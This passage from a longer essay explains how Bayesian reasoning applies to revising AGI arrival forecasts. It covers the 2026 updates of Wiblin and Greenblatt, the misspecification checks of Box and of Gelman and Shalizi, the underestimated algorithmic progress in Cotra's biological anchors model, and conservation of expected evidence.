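An outcome that a forecaster fully expected can't change their mind. Because a likelihood can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule sets a limit:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H)/P(E).

If someone gave this year's progress a 90% chance in advance, seeing it happen can raise a 10% hypothesis to 11.1% at most. The forecaster with the three hypotheses had given the record since 2020 only a 14% chance overall (the sum of the products in the first table), so that record could change their estimate a lot. If they had given it a 50% chance, it could at most have doubled the probability of their 10% hypothesis.

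Rob Wiblin's July review for 80,000 Hours follows this principle. He went through the year's evidence item by item, comparing each with what he had expected:

| Evidence from the first half of 2026 | Effect on Wiblin's AGI dates |
|---|---|
| Very useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed | Earlier |
| AI revenue grew even faster than he had expected | Earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research | Earlier |
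| Mythos put AI about three months ahead of schedule | Earlier |
| Longer thinking turned out to cost less than he had believed | Earlier |
| AI remained bad at messy real-world work | Later |
| A model disproved the unit distance conjecture | Unclear |
| METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months | None |

In total, his dates moved about one year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027. By July he found 2027 "imaginable" and 2028 plausible. METR's graph, perhaps the most-watched in AI, didn't affect his forecast because it matched his expectations.

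The item about thinking costs bears directly on Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires the AI to be no more expensive than a person. In January, Wiblin thought AI was on course to cost more than human labour. An analysis by Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, the cost per success had stayed around 3% of what a human would charge, even as the tasks got longer. This is one analysis of one set of software tasks, but it removed an obstacle Wiblin had taken seriously.

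Wiblin's five reasons for earlier dates aren't all independent, though. Companies bought more AI and Anthropic's researchers sped up partly because agents had become useful. His total of one year may allow for this, but he doesn't explain how he added the items up.

The mathematics item is now out of date. In July, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in the field. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, followed in November. He had said that a big flash of insight would change his mind, as opposed to methodical work with known tools. The Navier–Stokes result doesn't clearly qualify. Scientific American reports that the problem as written is solved, but that the mathematician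 Buckmaster insists on crediting the key ideas to two human mathematicians, Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba.

Fast progress can push a forecast later if the forecaster expected even faster progress. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought AI might reach time horizons of eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out that August. Instead, the time horizons METR measured were doubling about every 135 days. That was roughly 50% faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but slower than he had expected. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

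Then several models in a row beat his expectations, and in spring 2026 he raised the 15% again. The headline figure in Redwood Research's later post is just under 30%, but that is for a slightly easier milestone. He gives perhaps 26% for full automation. His odds had fallen by nearly half in 2025 and then doubled, so after more than a year of dramatic news he was about where he began. Greenblatt calls his numbers unstable, and says he moved them a moderate amount in one week just by thinking more. He avoids one kind of double counting. More useful AI speeds up AI research, but his forecasts already assumed this would happen as AI got closer to full automation, so he doesn't count it as separate evidence.

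### Why informed people differ

People who have seen the same evidence still disagree, mainly about three things.

How far AI's superb programming should move the estimate depends on whether training on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. If it does, the programming is a sign that today's methods are enough to reach AGI. Otherwise, AI would be about as likely to program this well even if AGI required another advance. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) mentions a senior employee of an AI company who moved to later dates when the reasoning models failed to generalise, because this ruled out one plausible route to very rapid progress.

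Greenblatt's experiments since then give mixed evidence. He set AI agents to work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour and whose results were easy and cheap to check. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, they did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. He had expected time horizons on the most easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are about 20 times as long.

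Greenblatt explains that developers can train a model on tasks that are easy to check, and the model can also write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes while it works. Only the benefit from training could carry over to tasks the model can't check itself. This makes me more cautious about treating giant software projects as evidence for AGI, though Greenblatt moved his own estimate earlier, partly because he hadn't expected AI to be able to do them by now.

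**Is a key ability missing?** The abilities most often named are learning on the job (often called continual learning), learning from few examples, and original insight. In October 2025 many people in the industry said that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it had continual learning or some other big improvement in design. Two months later Claude Opus 4.5 was completing large programming projects, though as far as Wiblin could tell there had been no progress on the supposed obstacles. So these abilities weren't necessary for programming projects, but they may still be necessary for running a shop, where employees learn much of what they know by working there.

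In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that today's models lack an ability people have. When people are stuck on a problem, they can improve how they represent it, sleep on it, and come back better at solving it. He says research on continual learning mostly addresses a different problem, how to stop models from forgetting things. Narayanan calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

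**Will growth in compute slow around 2030?** So far AI companies have expanded partly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses. At current rates, Wiblin expects little to be left to take by 2032, and the next step up might be training a single model for $1 trillion or $10 trillion. He therefore calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period. Greenblatt expects the slowdown to start within about three years.

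This dispute affects the prior. Unlike the other two, it hardly affects the likelihoods, because a slowdown in 2030 wouldn't have changed what happened before 2026. Suppose progress continues at today's pace for four years and at half that pace for the next six. The decade then contains seven years' worth of progress at today's pace. A forecaster who had given today's methods 10%, assuming a steady pace, might cut that to 7% and move the other 3 percentage points to "decades away". The posterior for today's methods then falls from 36% to 28%.

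Automated AI research could make up for the lost compute, or it could do little without more chips for experiments. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of their PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet the field has progressed at a roughly constant rate, perhaps because the remaining problems keep getting harder. Wiblin thinks that if AI replaced all of Anthropic's staff, progress might be only twice as fast, or it might be 10 or 20 times as fast.

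### Who has moved in 2026

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company to automate all work, are the best-known forecasters with late AGI dates. In 2025 they put AGI in 2045 or later and rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They still expect AI to eventually make the world economy double every year or two. FutureSearch's tracker includes both, so if either revised their date in early 2026, they moved it earlier.

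Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out another long view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and Narayanan's keynote shows that he still holds it. Their "decades" refer mostly to how long society will take to adapt. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones, and reorganising factories around electricity took about 40 years. Narayanan even agrees that AGI is already here by some definitions, because existing AI could transform the economy once people have rebuilt their work around it.

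So this view is weaker evidence about the date of AGI than it seems. Davidson's definition requires AI to be able to do the work at a competitive price, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the three-hypothesis calculation, slow adoption is weak evidence for "decades away". Narayanan's findings on reliability are more relevant. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose sharply on his team's tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks there is still a very long way to go to humanlike AI, unless self-improving AI causes a sudden break.

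New models haven't changed Narayanan and Kapoor's position much, and their theory implies that they shouldn't. When GPT-5 disappointed people, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told readers that this was no reason to join their side. That is consistent with the theory, but it also means that evidence about capabilities can do little to confirm or refute their main claim. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, does make a claim about capabilities. He argues that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. However, superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI.

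Forecasters with early dates have moved them earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the end of 2025 and spring 2026, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The summer update brought the dates slightly closer again. The simplest version of its forecast uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and extrapolates uplift minus 1, as described earlier. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and would be 20 with an automated coder, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, which gives spring 2028. If uplift is only 1.04 today, roughly his lower limit, the same calculation gives early 2030.

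These forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they should be earlier than an ordinary forecast. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, still found the model too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, in part because the model might be wrong in ways nobody has noticed.

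The boldest prediction is Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects events to have clearly refuted it by the middle of that year. A miss would count against that forecast much more than against AGI by 2036.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should be confident that AGI is near or far off. His median is 2038 for transformative AI, roughly AI that doubles the pace of science and is capable of taking over the world, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. His main reason is that well-informed people with different kinds of expertise still disagree, and a narrow forecast requires near-certainty that most of them are wrong. The experts' forecasts are also broader than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, in the first half of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for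 AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable approach. Mixing protects against one of them being badly wrong, but not against a mistake they share, such as trusting the same benchmarks. It also gives them equal weight, whereas Bayes' rule would favour whoever had made the recent record seem most likely. But there have been so few independent surprises that the weights should still be close to equal. A one-year change like Wiblin's is then small compared with the width of the mixture.

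## When should a surprise lead to dropping the model?

A forecaster should repair a model if its failure traces back to a measurable input, and drop it if the only way to save it is to pick new inputs until the answer looks right. Bayes' rule can't be used to decide between the two, because it only moves probability among the hypotheses the forecaster started with. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, even if all the hypotheses are wrong. The calculation would still have given 36%, 43% and 21% if none of the three hypotheses about today's methods had been true.

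### When every hypothesis is wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its parameter settings describes the process that produced the data. For example, a forecaster might watch tosses of a fair coin but consider only two possibilities, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight makes the odds 6,561 to 1. The forecaster is then nearly certain of one false hypothesis, and further tosses may make them nearly certain of the other.

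Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved general results about such cases. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a certain set of parameter values, but that set can contain more than one value, and the posterior may never settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much more flexible models. The posterior gathers near the settings with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a setting θ and a true process q, the divergence is

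D(θ) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y | θ)),

which measures how badly θ underrates the outcomes that really occur. The coin's two settings have the same divergence, so neither wins for good. If one setting is closer to the truth, it wins, however bad it is. Someone who thinks the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise only 4 or 8 points a year would, at the recent rate of 14, become almost certain of 8 and still expect too little progress every year.

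Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that a model's least bad setting can also be far off on the quantity that matters. A model could fit the benchmark scores better than its rivals and still predict the arrival of AGI very poorly.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

The usual remedy is to work out what the model predicted before the data came in, and see whether the data look like that. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, treated this as a separate kind of inference, which he called criticism, to alternate with estimation by Bayes' rule. A model with the prior p(θ) implies a probability for every possible set of data:

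p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The check adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one that occurred. If the total is tiny, some part of the model is probably wrong, possibly the prior.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box 1982) gives the example of a statistician who expects a success rate of about 20%, as confidently as if they had already seen 20 trials, and then runs ten more. If three succeed, the check gives 42%, and there is no reason to question the model. If eight succeed, it gives 0.13%. Bayes' rule produces an updated estimate in both cases. After eight successes, it puts the expected success rate at 40%, twice what the statistician believed and half of what the new trials showed, and nothing in the calculation signals a problem.

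Comparing several models by their posterior probabilities doesn't replace this check. Suppose three models end up with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than those three together, the third model's probability should be about 0.1%. Box argues that checking the third model's predictions could reveal that it is wrong, and that the pattern of its errors could suggest the fourth.

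Gelman and Shalizi describe replacing a model in their own research on income and voting in American states. Their first model gave income the same effect in every state, and graphs showed that it didn't fit the survey data. When they let the effect vary, they learned that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Rejecting a model also doesn't require having a better one. Physicists at the start of the twentieth century could tell from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

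Even a correct model fails a test at the 5% level one time in twenty, so a forecaster who runs twenty independent tests has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. Passing a test also means little if a false model would have passed too. Gelman and Shalizi follow the philosopher Deborah Mayo in calling a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error if there were one.

Comparing recorded forecasts of AI progress with the results is a check in Box's sense. The 2021 forecasts for the MATH benchmark failed this check badly, since the result was in the far tail of the forecast distribution. That was a good reason to distrust the reasoning behind the forecasts, but it didn't show what to believe instead.

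### A reserve for being wrong

A forecaster who wants to stay within Bayes' rule can add a reserve hypothesis, "the model is wrong", and give it some probability in advance. Suppose the model gets 95% and the reserve 5%. The model gave the progress that occurred a 1% chance, and the reserve gave it 50%. The reserve's posterior is

(0.05 × 0.50)/(0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%.

One surprise is enough to make the forecaster mostly distrust the model. The 1% chance the model gave the surprise is realistic, since superforecasters in 2022 gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The size of the reserve matters less than one might expect, since even a reserve that started at 1% would have risen to 34%.

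The trouble is that nobody knows what "the model is wrong" predicts. The 50% was made up, and the forecaster also needs to know how likely AGI is if the model is wrong. The next table assumes that the model gives AGI a 10% chance by 2036, and tries different answers to both questions:

| Chance the reserve gave to the observed progress | Reserve afterwards | AGI by 2036 if the reserve implies 5% | If it implies 20% | If it implies 50% |
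|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 34% | 8.3% | 13% | 24% |
| 50% | 72% | 6.4% | 17% | 39% |

The same surprise can raise the estimate to 39% or lower it to 6.4%. It lowers the estimate if the most likely way for the model to be wrong is that benchmarks are easier than real work, because fast progress on them would then be weak evidence about AGI.

Gelman and Shalizi therefore argue that adding "none of the above" is more than a small technical fix. Even if someone could calculate how probable the data are under that hypothesis, including it would generally change the results substantially.

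Physicists have tried to make the reserve more specific. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) concerns supersymmetry, a proposed theory in which every known particle has a partner. Physicists often combine it with another proposal, grand unification. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry, grand unification or the two together could explain, the paper's model adds a separate hypothesis that some other theory can explain it. An AGI forecaster could similarly list specific ways their model might be wrong. If half of the 72% goes to "all of AI is advancing faster than the model allows", with a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, and half to "the tests were easier than they looked", with a 5% chance, the overall estimate is 23%. That estimate is no more reliable than its inputs, but listing them lets other people dispute them.

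### What went wrong with biological anchors

The best-documented surprise in AGI forecasting is the failure of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, an inside-view model based on compute. It forecasts when someone could afford to train transformative AI, roughly AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, which isn't quite the same as AGI.

The model counts effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

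log(compute needed/compute now)/log g.

The anchors are guesses at the compute needed. One is the computation in a human lifetime of learning, another is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, and a third uses the size of the genome to estimate the size of the AI. The other three assume a model of about brain size and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reproduces Cotra's weights in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. The three brain-sized anchors had 65% between them, evolution and the genome had 10% each, and the lifetime anchor had 5%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% outside the six anchors.

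But the big error was in g, and those weights offered no protection against it. Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and that it grew about 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and the price of compute, but didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives much the same rate, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year.

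Small differences in g have large effects because they compound. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve factors of ten. At a constant rate, crossing it from 2020 would take this long:

| What the forecaster corrects | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
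| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had a transformative model to practise on, and that such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems. Her adjustment was in the wrong direction, though her reasons were sensible. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simple gains have already been made, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

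The forecast would have been wrong even without the adjustment. A halving every 16 months means that algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year, which still gives a wait of 18 years in the simple calculation. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

### Repair or refutation?

Astral Codex Ten treats the failure as repairable because effective compute has turned out to be a useful measure of AI progress, growth has been fairly smooth, and a related model by Davidson, with corrected numbers, gives AGI in about 2030. Davidson published that model in 2023, separately from his semi-informative prior. It adds to Cotra's approach the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

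The 2030 date comes from a 2025 update by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, and corrected growth rates explain only part of it. The update forecasts when AI could do virtually all economic work, including physical work, so its dates fall slightly later than AGI would. It changed two things:

| Version of Davidson's 2023 model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
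| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over several scenarios | 2030 |

Crox calls the new growth rates, which are measured, straightforward and uncontroversial. He puts actual growth at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model, an even larger error than Astral Codex Ten's figures show. He admits that the lower compute requirement, which is a judgement, is more debatable. He guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes a million times more effective compute. Applied to the AI systems of 2024, those two assumptions put full automation at 2 × 10³² operations. The original requirement was 5,000 times higher, at 10³⁶.

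So the growth rates were corrected, but the requirement was replaced. Crox's figure depends on a guess about what AI could already do, not on a comparison with brains. The guess may be good, but it is new evidence added to the model, so the part of the date that follows from it does not count in the model's favor. Astral Codex Ten's remark that 2030 "matches the current vibes" is not confirmation either, because people who share those vibes chose the guess.

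Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and thought the whole method was unsound. In a 2021 dialogue quoted in a wiki entry, *Moore's Law*, he told the modellers that if AGI came in 2040, it would come "via some route that you don't know how to take". *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* takes his side. Averaging estimates reduces random error only if whatever produced them has some connection to reality. The essay's best evidence against the anchors is that more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AGI. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain learning tasks of hours to days, hardly changes the result. That defends the median but not the width of the distribution, which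 came partly from anchors that perhaps nobody should have included.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* also argues that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they improved AI by letting it think for longer, and GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used a hundred times its predecessor's. A commenter replied that longer thinking soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, though on METR's software tasks it has stayed far cheaper. But reasoning models can't explain the main error, because Cotra's figure was already wrong in 2020. Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms had been improving almost threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023, before any of those models existed.

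The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that an elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses. He thought the crucial one was that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing power, would continue. He also mentioned briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on very little research, a point that turned out to matter more than his main argument. Fixing any one rough guess doesn't answer his general criticism, because the others remain.

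Hobbhahn repaired the model about two years after Cotra's report. He assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model, and he changed the weights on the anchors, which together moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036. His estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, was an improvement but still too low. Some of his other changes look worse now. He raised the combined weight on the lifetime and short-task anchors from 25% to 34%, or 56% in his aggressive version, yet Astral Codex Ten considers the short-task anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI hasn't arrived. A repaired model can therefore give a better date partly because of changes that made it worse.

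Hobbhahn's most useful criticism is that Cotra treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers when they should have been distributions. This affects whether the surprise refutes the model. Taken literally, a model with 30% annual progress gave no chance to 200%. Suppose instead that Cotra had given the halving time a median of 2.6 years, with one standard deviation being a factor of two. The actual figure of about eight months would then have had roughly a 2% chance. With a standard deviation of a factor of three, the chance would have been about 10%. If she had also reserved 5% probability for the model being wrong, and the result had a 50% chance in that case, the 5% would rise to 57% with the narrower distribution and 21% with the wider one.

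On balance, the surprise refuted Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress and left most of the rest of the model untested. Faster growth in effective compute shows how quickly AI is moving through the range covered by the anchors, but not where in that range AGI lies or whether it lies there. The evidence best supports the revision that gives a date of 2034, though even that date assumes Davidson's original compute requirement.

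### Can progress refute the semi-informative prior?

Evidence about capabilities can't refute Davidson's semi-informative prior, because the model doesn't assign probabilities to such evidence. There have been two other checks on the prior. With calendar-year trials, the model gave a 98.4% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2026, and it passed that check. This was not a severe test, since models that put AGI in 2035 or centuries away would also have passed. The second check was of the forecasts for spending on compute, which failed. But a forecaster can replace those inputs with the actual figures, and doing so lowered the estimate or left it roughly unchanged.

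Davidson argued that the framework's trials needn't correspond to anything real. In his view, only the resulting probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires matters, and other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would give similar answers. That is a fair defence of using a simple model, but it makes the framework even harder to refute, because discovering how AI research really works can't count against the prior.

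Progress can instead make the prior irrelevant. Suppose one forecaster starts at 3% and another at 10%. If the evidence of progress has a likelihood ratio of 5, as in the calculation with three hypotheses, they end up at 13% and 36%, so the choice of prior still matters a lot. If the ratio were 1,000, they would end up at 97% and 99%, and the choice of first-trial probability would hardly matter. The ratio for the evidence at the end of 2026 looks much closer to 5 than to 1,000. The prior is therefore still useful as a starting point, but someone who gives 3% to 5% as their forecast is ignoring most of what they know.

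### Choosing what to do with a failed model

Repairing a model makes sense when someone can identify the faulty part and measure its correct value without using the model's own forecast. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress meets this standard, because Epoch AI could estimate it from training runs and would have got the same answer whether AGI was due in 2030 or 2130. The case for repair is stronger if the rest of the model has done well, as the forecasts of spending and prices did.

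If a model's predictions keep missing and nobody can find the reason, the forecaster should give the model less weight. Comparing it with a reserve hypothesis or a rival forecast shows roughly how much less, provided the forecaster tries several values for the unknown numbers. Related misses count only once, so five benchmarks that rose together are one failed prediction. A model that was right about the direction of progress but wrong about its speed should lose less weight than one that predicted progress would stop.

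One reason to drop a model altogether is that it can't produce anything like what happened under any setting a reasonable person would accept. Another is that each new result requires another adjustment, supported only by the result it explains. A forecaster can also drop a model for one purpose and keep it for another. For example, biological anchors remain a decent way to organise data on the growth of effective compute, even for someone who thinks the reasoning from nematodes was nonsense.

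Refitting is tempting because a forecaster who already has an answer in mind can nearly always find inputs that produce it. Davidson says he sometimes chose inputs partly by whether the resulting chance of AGI looked reasonable. That is defensible when nobody has better information, but someone whose idea of "reasonable" has changed since 2020 could do the same, get a higher probability, and mistake it for independent support for their new view. The calendar-year version with one virtual success offers some protection, because it can't give more than a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years unless the forecaster changes the start date.

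Known facts can support a new model. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) cites a calculation that the anomaly favours his theory over Newton's by about 30 to 1. But someone who has shaped a theory around the evidence may overestimate how strongly the theory predicted it. Later observations addressed that worry for general relativity by confirming its prediction of how gravity bends light.

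Bayes' rule doesn't specify what prior to give a hypothesis that someone invented to fit the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges this and addresses it by including every reasonable hypothesis from the start, each with a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. A hypothesis that merely lists the data needs a long program, so it gets a tiny prior. No computer can calculate K in general, but forecasters can borrow the idea. If they tried 16 equally plausible adjustments and kept the one that fit, specifying which one they kept takes four bits, so they should start that version with a sixteenth of the prior they would give the whole group.

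It also matters whether forecasters choose their changes to a model before or after seeing its output. Hobbhahn says he collected his disagreements with Cotra's report before running the model, and that he would have argued for later dates if the model had produced them. Box recommended presenting several plausible models and planning the next round of data collection to tell them apart. For AGI forecasts, this means publishing the old version beside the repaired one, showing how far each change moved the date, and recording what the new version predicts next.

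Crox did much of this. In his aggressive scenario, AI could automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In his central scenario, AI could automate half of AI research by the end of 2027 and would be better than people at practically every mental task that takes less than a week. A year later, it could automate virtually all economic work. He made these predictions after the repair, so they will test it in a way that agreement with today's opinions can't.

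## Can repeated moves towards earlier dates be rational?

A forecaster can rationally raise their probability of AGI by 2036 five years in a row, provided that each rise was uncertain beforehand and the possible fall was large enough to balance it. It is a mistake to expect, on average, to hold a higher probability next year than this year, because that expectation is already a reason to raise the probability today.

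### Today's probability is an average

Let H be the claim that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, and let E be some result that the forecaster will soon hear about, such as a new model passing a certain score. The rules of probability require

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, P(H | E) is what they will believe about H if E happens, and P(H | not E) is what they will believe if it doesn't. Their probability for H today therefore equals the average of the probabilities they could hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence, and a forecaster who follows it is coherent.

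Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by some date at 20%, and sees a 60% chance of good news about AI progress that would raise their estimate to 30%. They must balance this with a 40% chance of bad news that would lower it to 5%, since 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If they look harder at the bad news and decide it would only lower their estimate to 15%, the average is 24%, so their original 20% was too low.

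The principle restricts the average change in a forecast, but it doesn't require rises and falls to be equally likely. This forecaster knows their estimate will probably rise, but they can't move to 30% in advance because the less likely fall would be larger than the likely rise.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to AI risk in a 2023 essay. He noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even though they had expected better models. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate should therefore already be 42%, and a scary smart GPT-6 should raise it by only eight points.

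Carlsmith worries that people will say 18% today, because a frightening model feels abstract from a distance, and then jump to 50% when they see it. He thinks he made this error himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw such a machine, he would be about 92% sure of being fine. On reflection he didn't expect to feel that confident, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

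The treatment of expected progress is the part that also applies to arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will stay on trend for the next two years. They would give AGI by 2036 a 30% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so their estimate now should be 25%. If AI stays on trend and they then give 45%, either something else surprised them or they never really believed the 80%.

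Carlsmith's reliance on fear applies less well to estimates of when AGI arrives. He trusts his future self's alarm partly because the danger of a machine is hard to judge before it exists. How close AI is to AGI is also hard to judge, but forecasters can check their views against dated results as AI progresses.

He also warns against using coherence as an excuse to stay near a bad estimate. Someone who gave a silly number last year should admit that it was wrong and move to the best number they can find, even if they would have thought such a move very unlikely at the time.

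### "Just update all the way"

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* explains why, when someone's probability has risen slowly for years, jumping straight to where the trend leads can be a mistake. In its example, the world is heading for an AI catastrophe unless somebody solves alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, at some unknown moment. Every month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely. The slow rise is coherent because a solution would make the probability fall sharply.

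Arrival dates have a similar structure if the main worry is that progress will stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress has a 15% chance of stalling in each of the next five years. The forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by a fixed date if progress stalls, and a 60% chance if it continues through all five years.

| Years without a stall | Chance of getting that far | AGI by the fixed date |
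|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 28% |
| 1 | 85% | 32% |
| 2 | 72% | 38% |
| 3 | 61% | 44% |
| 4 | 52% | 51% |
| 5 | 44% | 60% |

There is a 44% chance that this forecaster will raise their estimate every year, and no step in the table is an error. Starting at 60% would ignore the 56% chance that AI stalls.

The advice is right in other cases. If someone doubted that AGI was near only because AI couldn't do one particular thing, and AI then does it, they should move the whole way instead of finding a new reason for each step. Small steps are also hard to defend after years of errors in the same direction, and Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little of AI over the preceding 18 months.

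But repeated moves towards earlier dates can also mean that someone has moved too far. A commenter under the same essay points out that people can overshoot by counting shared evidence again each time somebody else announces a change of mind. The correction is then to move back towards later dates, and following the trend further would add to the error.

### How far can a coherent forecast travel?

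The averaging rule limits how often large rises can happen. Follow a forecast that starts at p until the first moment it reaches some higher value x, and call the chance that this ever happens q. If the forecast gets there, its value is x. If it never does, its final value is at least zero. The average must still be p, so p is at least qx, and therefore

q ≤ p/x.

A coherent forecast of 8% has at most a 50% chance of later doubling, a 16% chance of reaching 50%, and a 10% chance of reaching 80%. By the same argument, applied to the chance that AGI does *not* arrive, a forecast of p falls to a lower value y with probability at most (1 − p)/(1 − y).

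The bound holds whether the evidence is new or was deliberately set aside by the forecaster. Davidson's isolated person, whose estimate was 8% in 2021, should have given at most a 16% chance that learning everything about AI would raise it to 50%. In the calculation with three hypotheses, the probability that today's methods suffice rose from 10% to 36%. The bound limits the chance of such a rise to 28%. The forecaster had given the evidence that caused it a 14% chance, which is within that limit, so the rise was coherent.

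Many forecasters exceeding the bound together is weak evidence that they updated irrationally. Suppose a hundred forecasters start at 8% and forty of them reach 50%. That would be strong evidence if they were forecasting a hundred unrelated events, but they are all forecasting the same event and reading the same news, so one surprise could have moved all forty.

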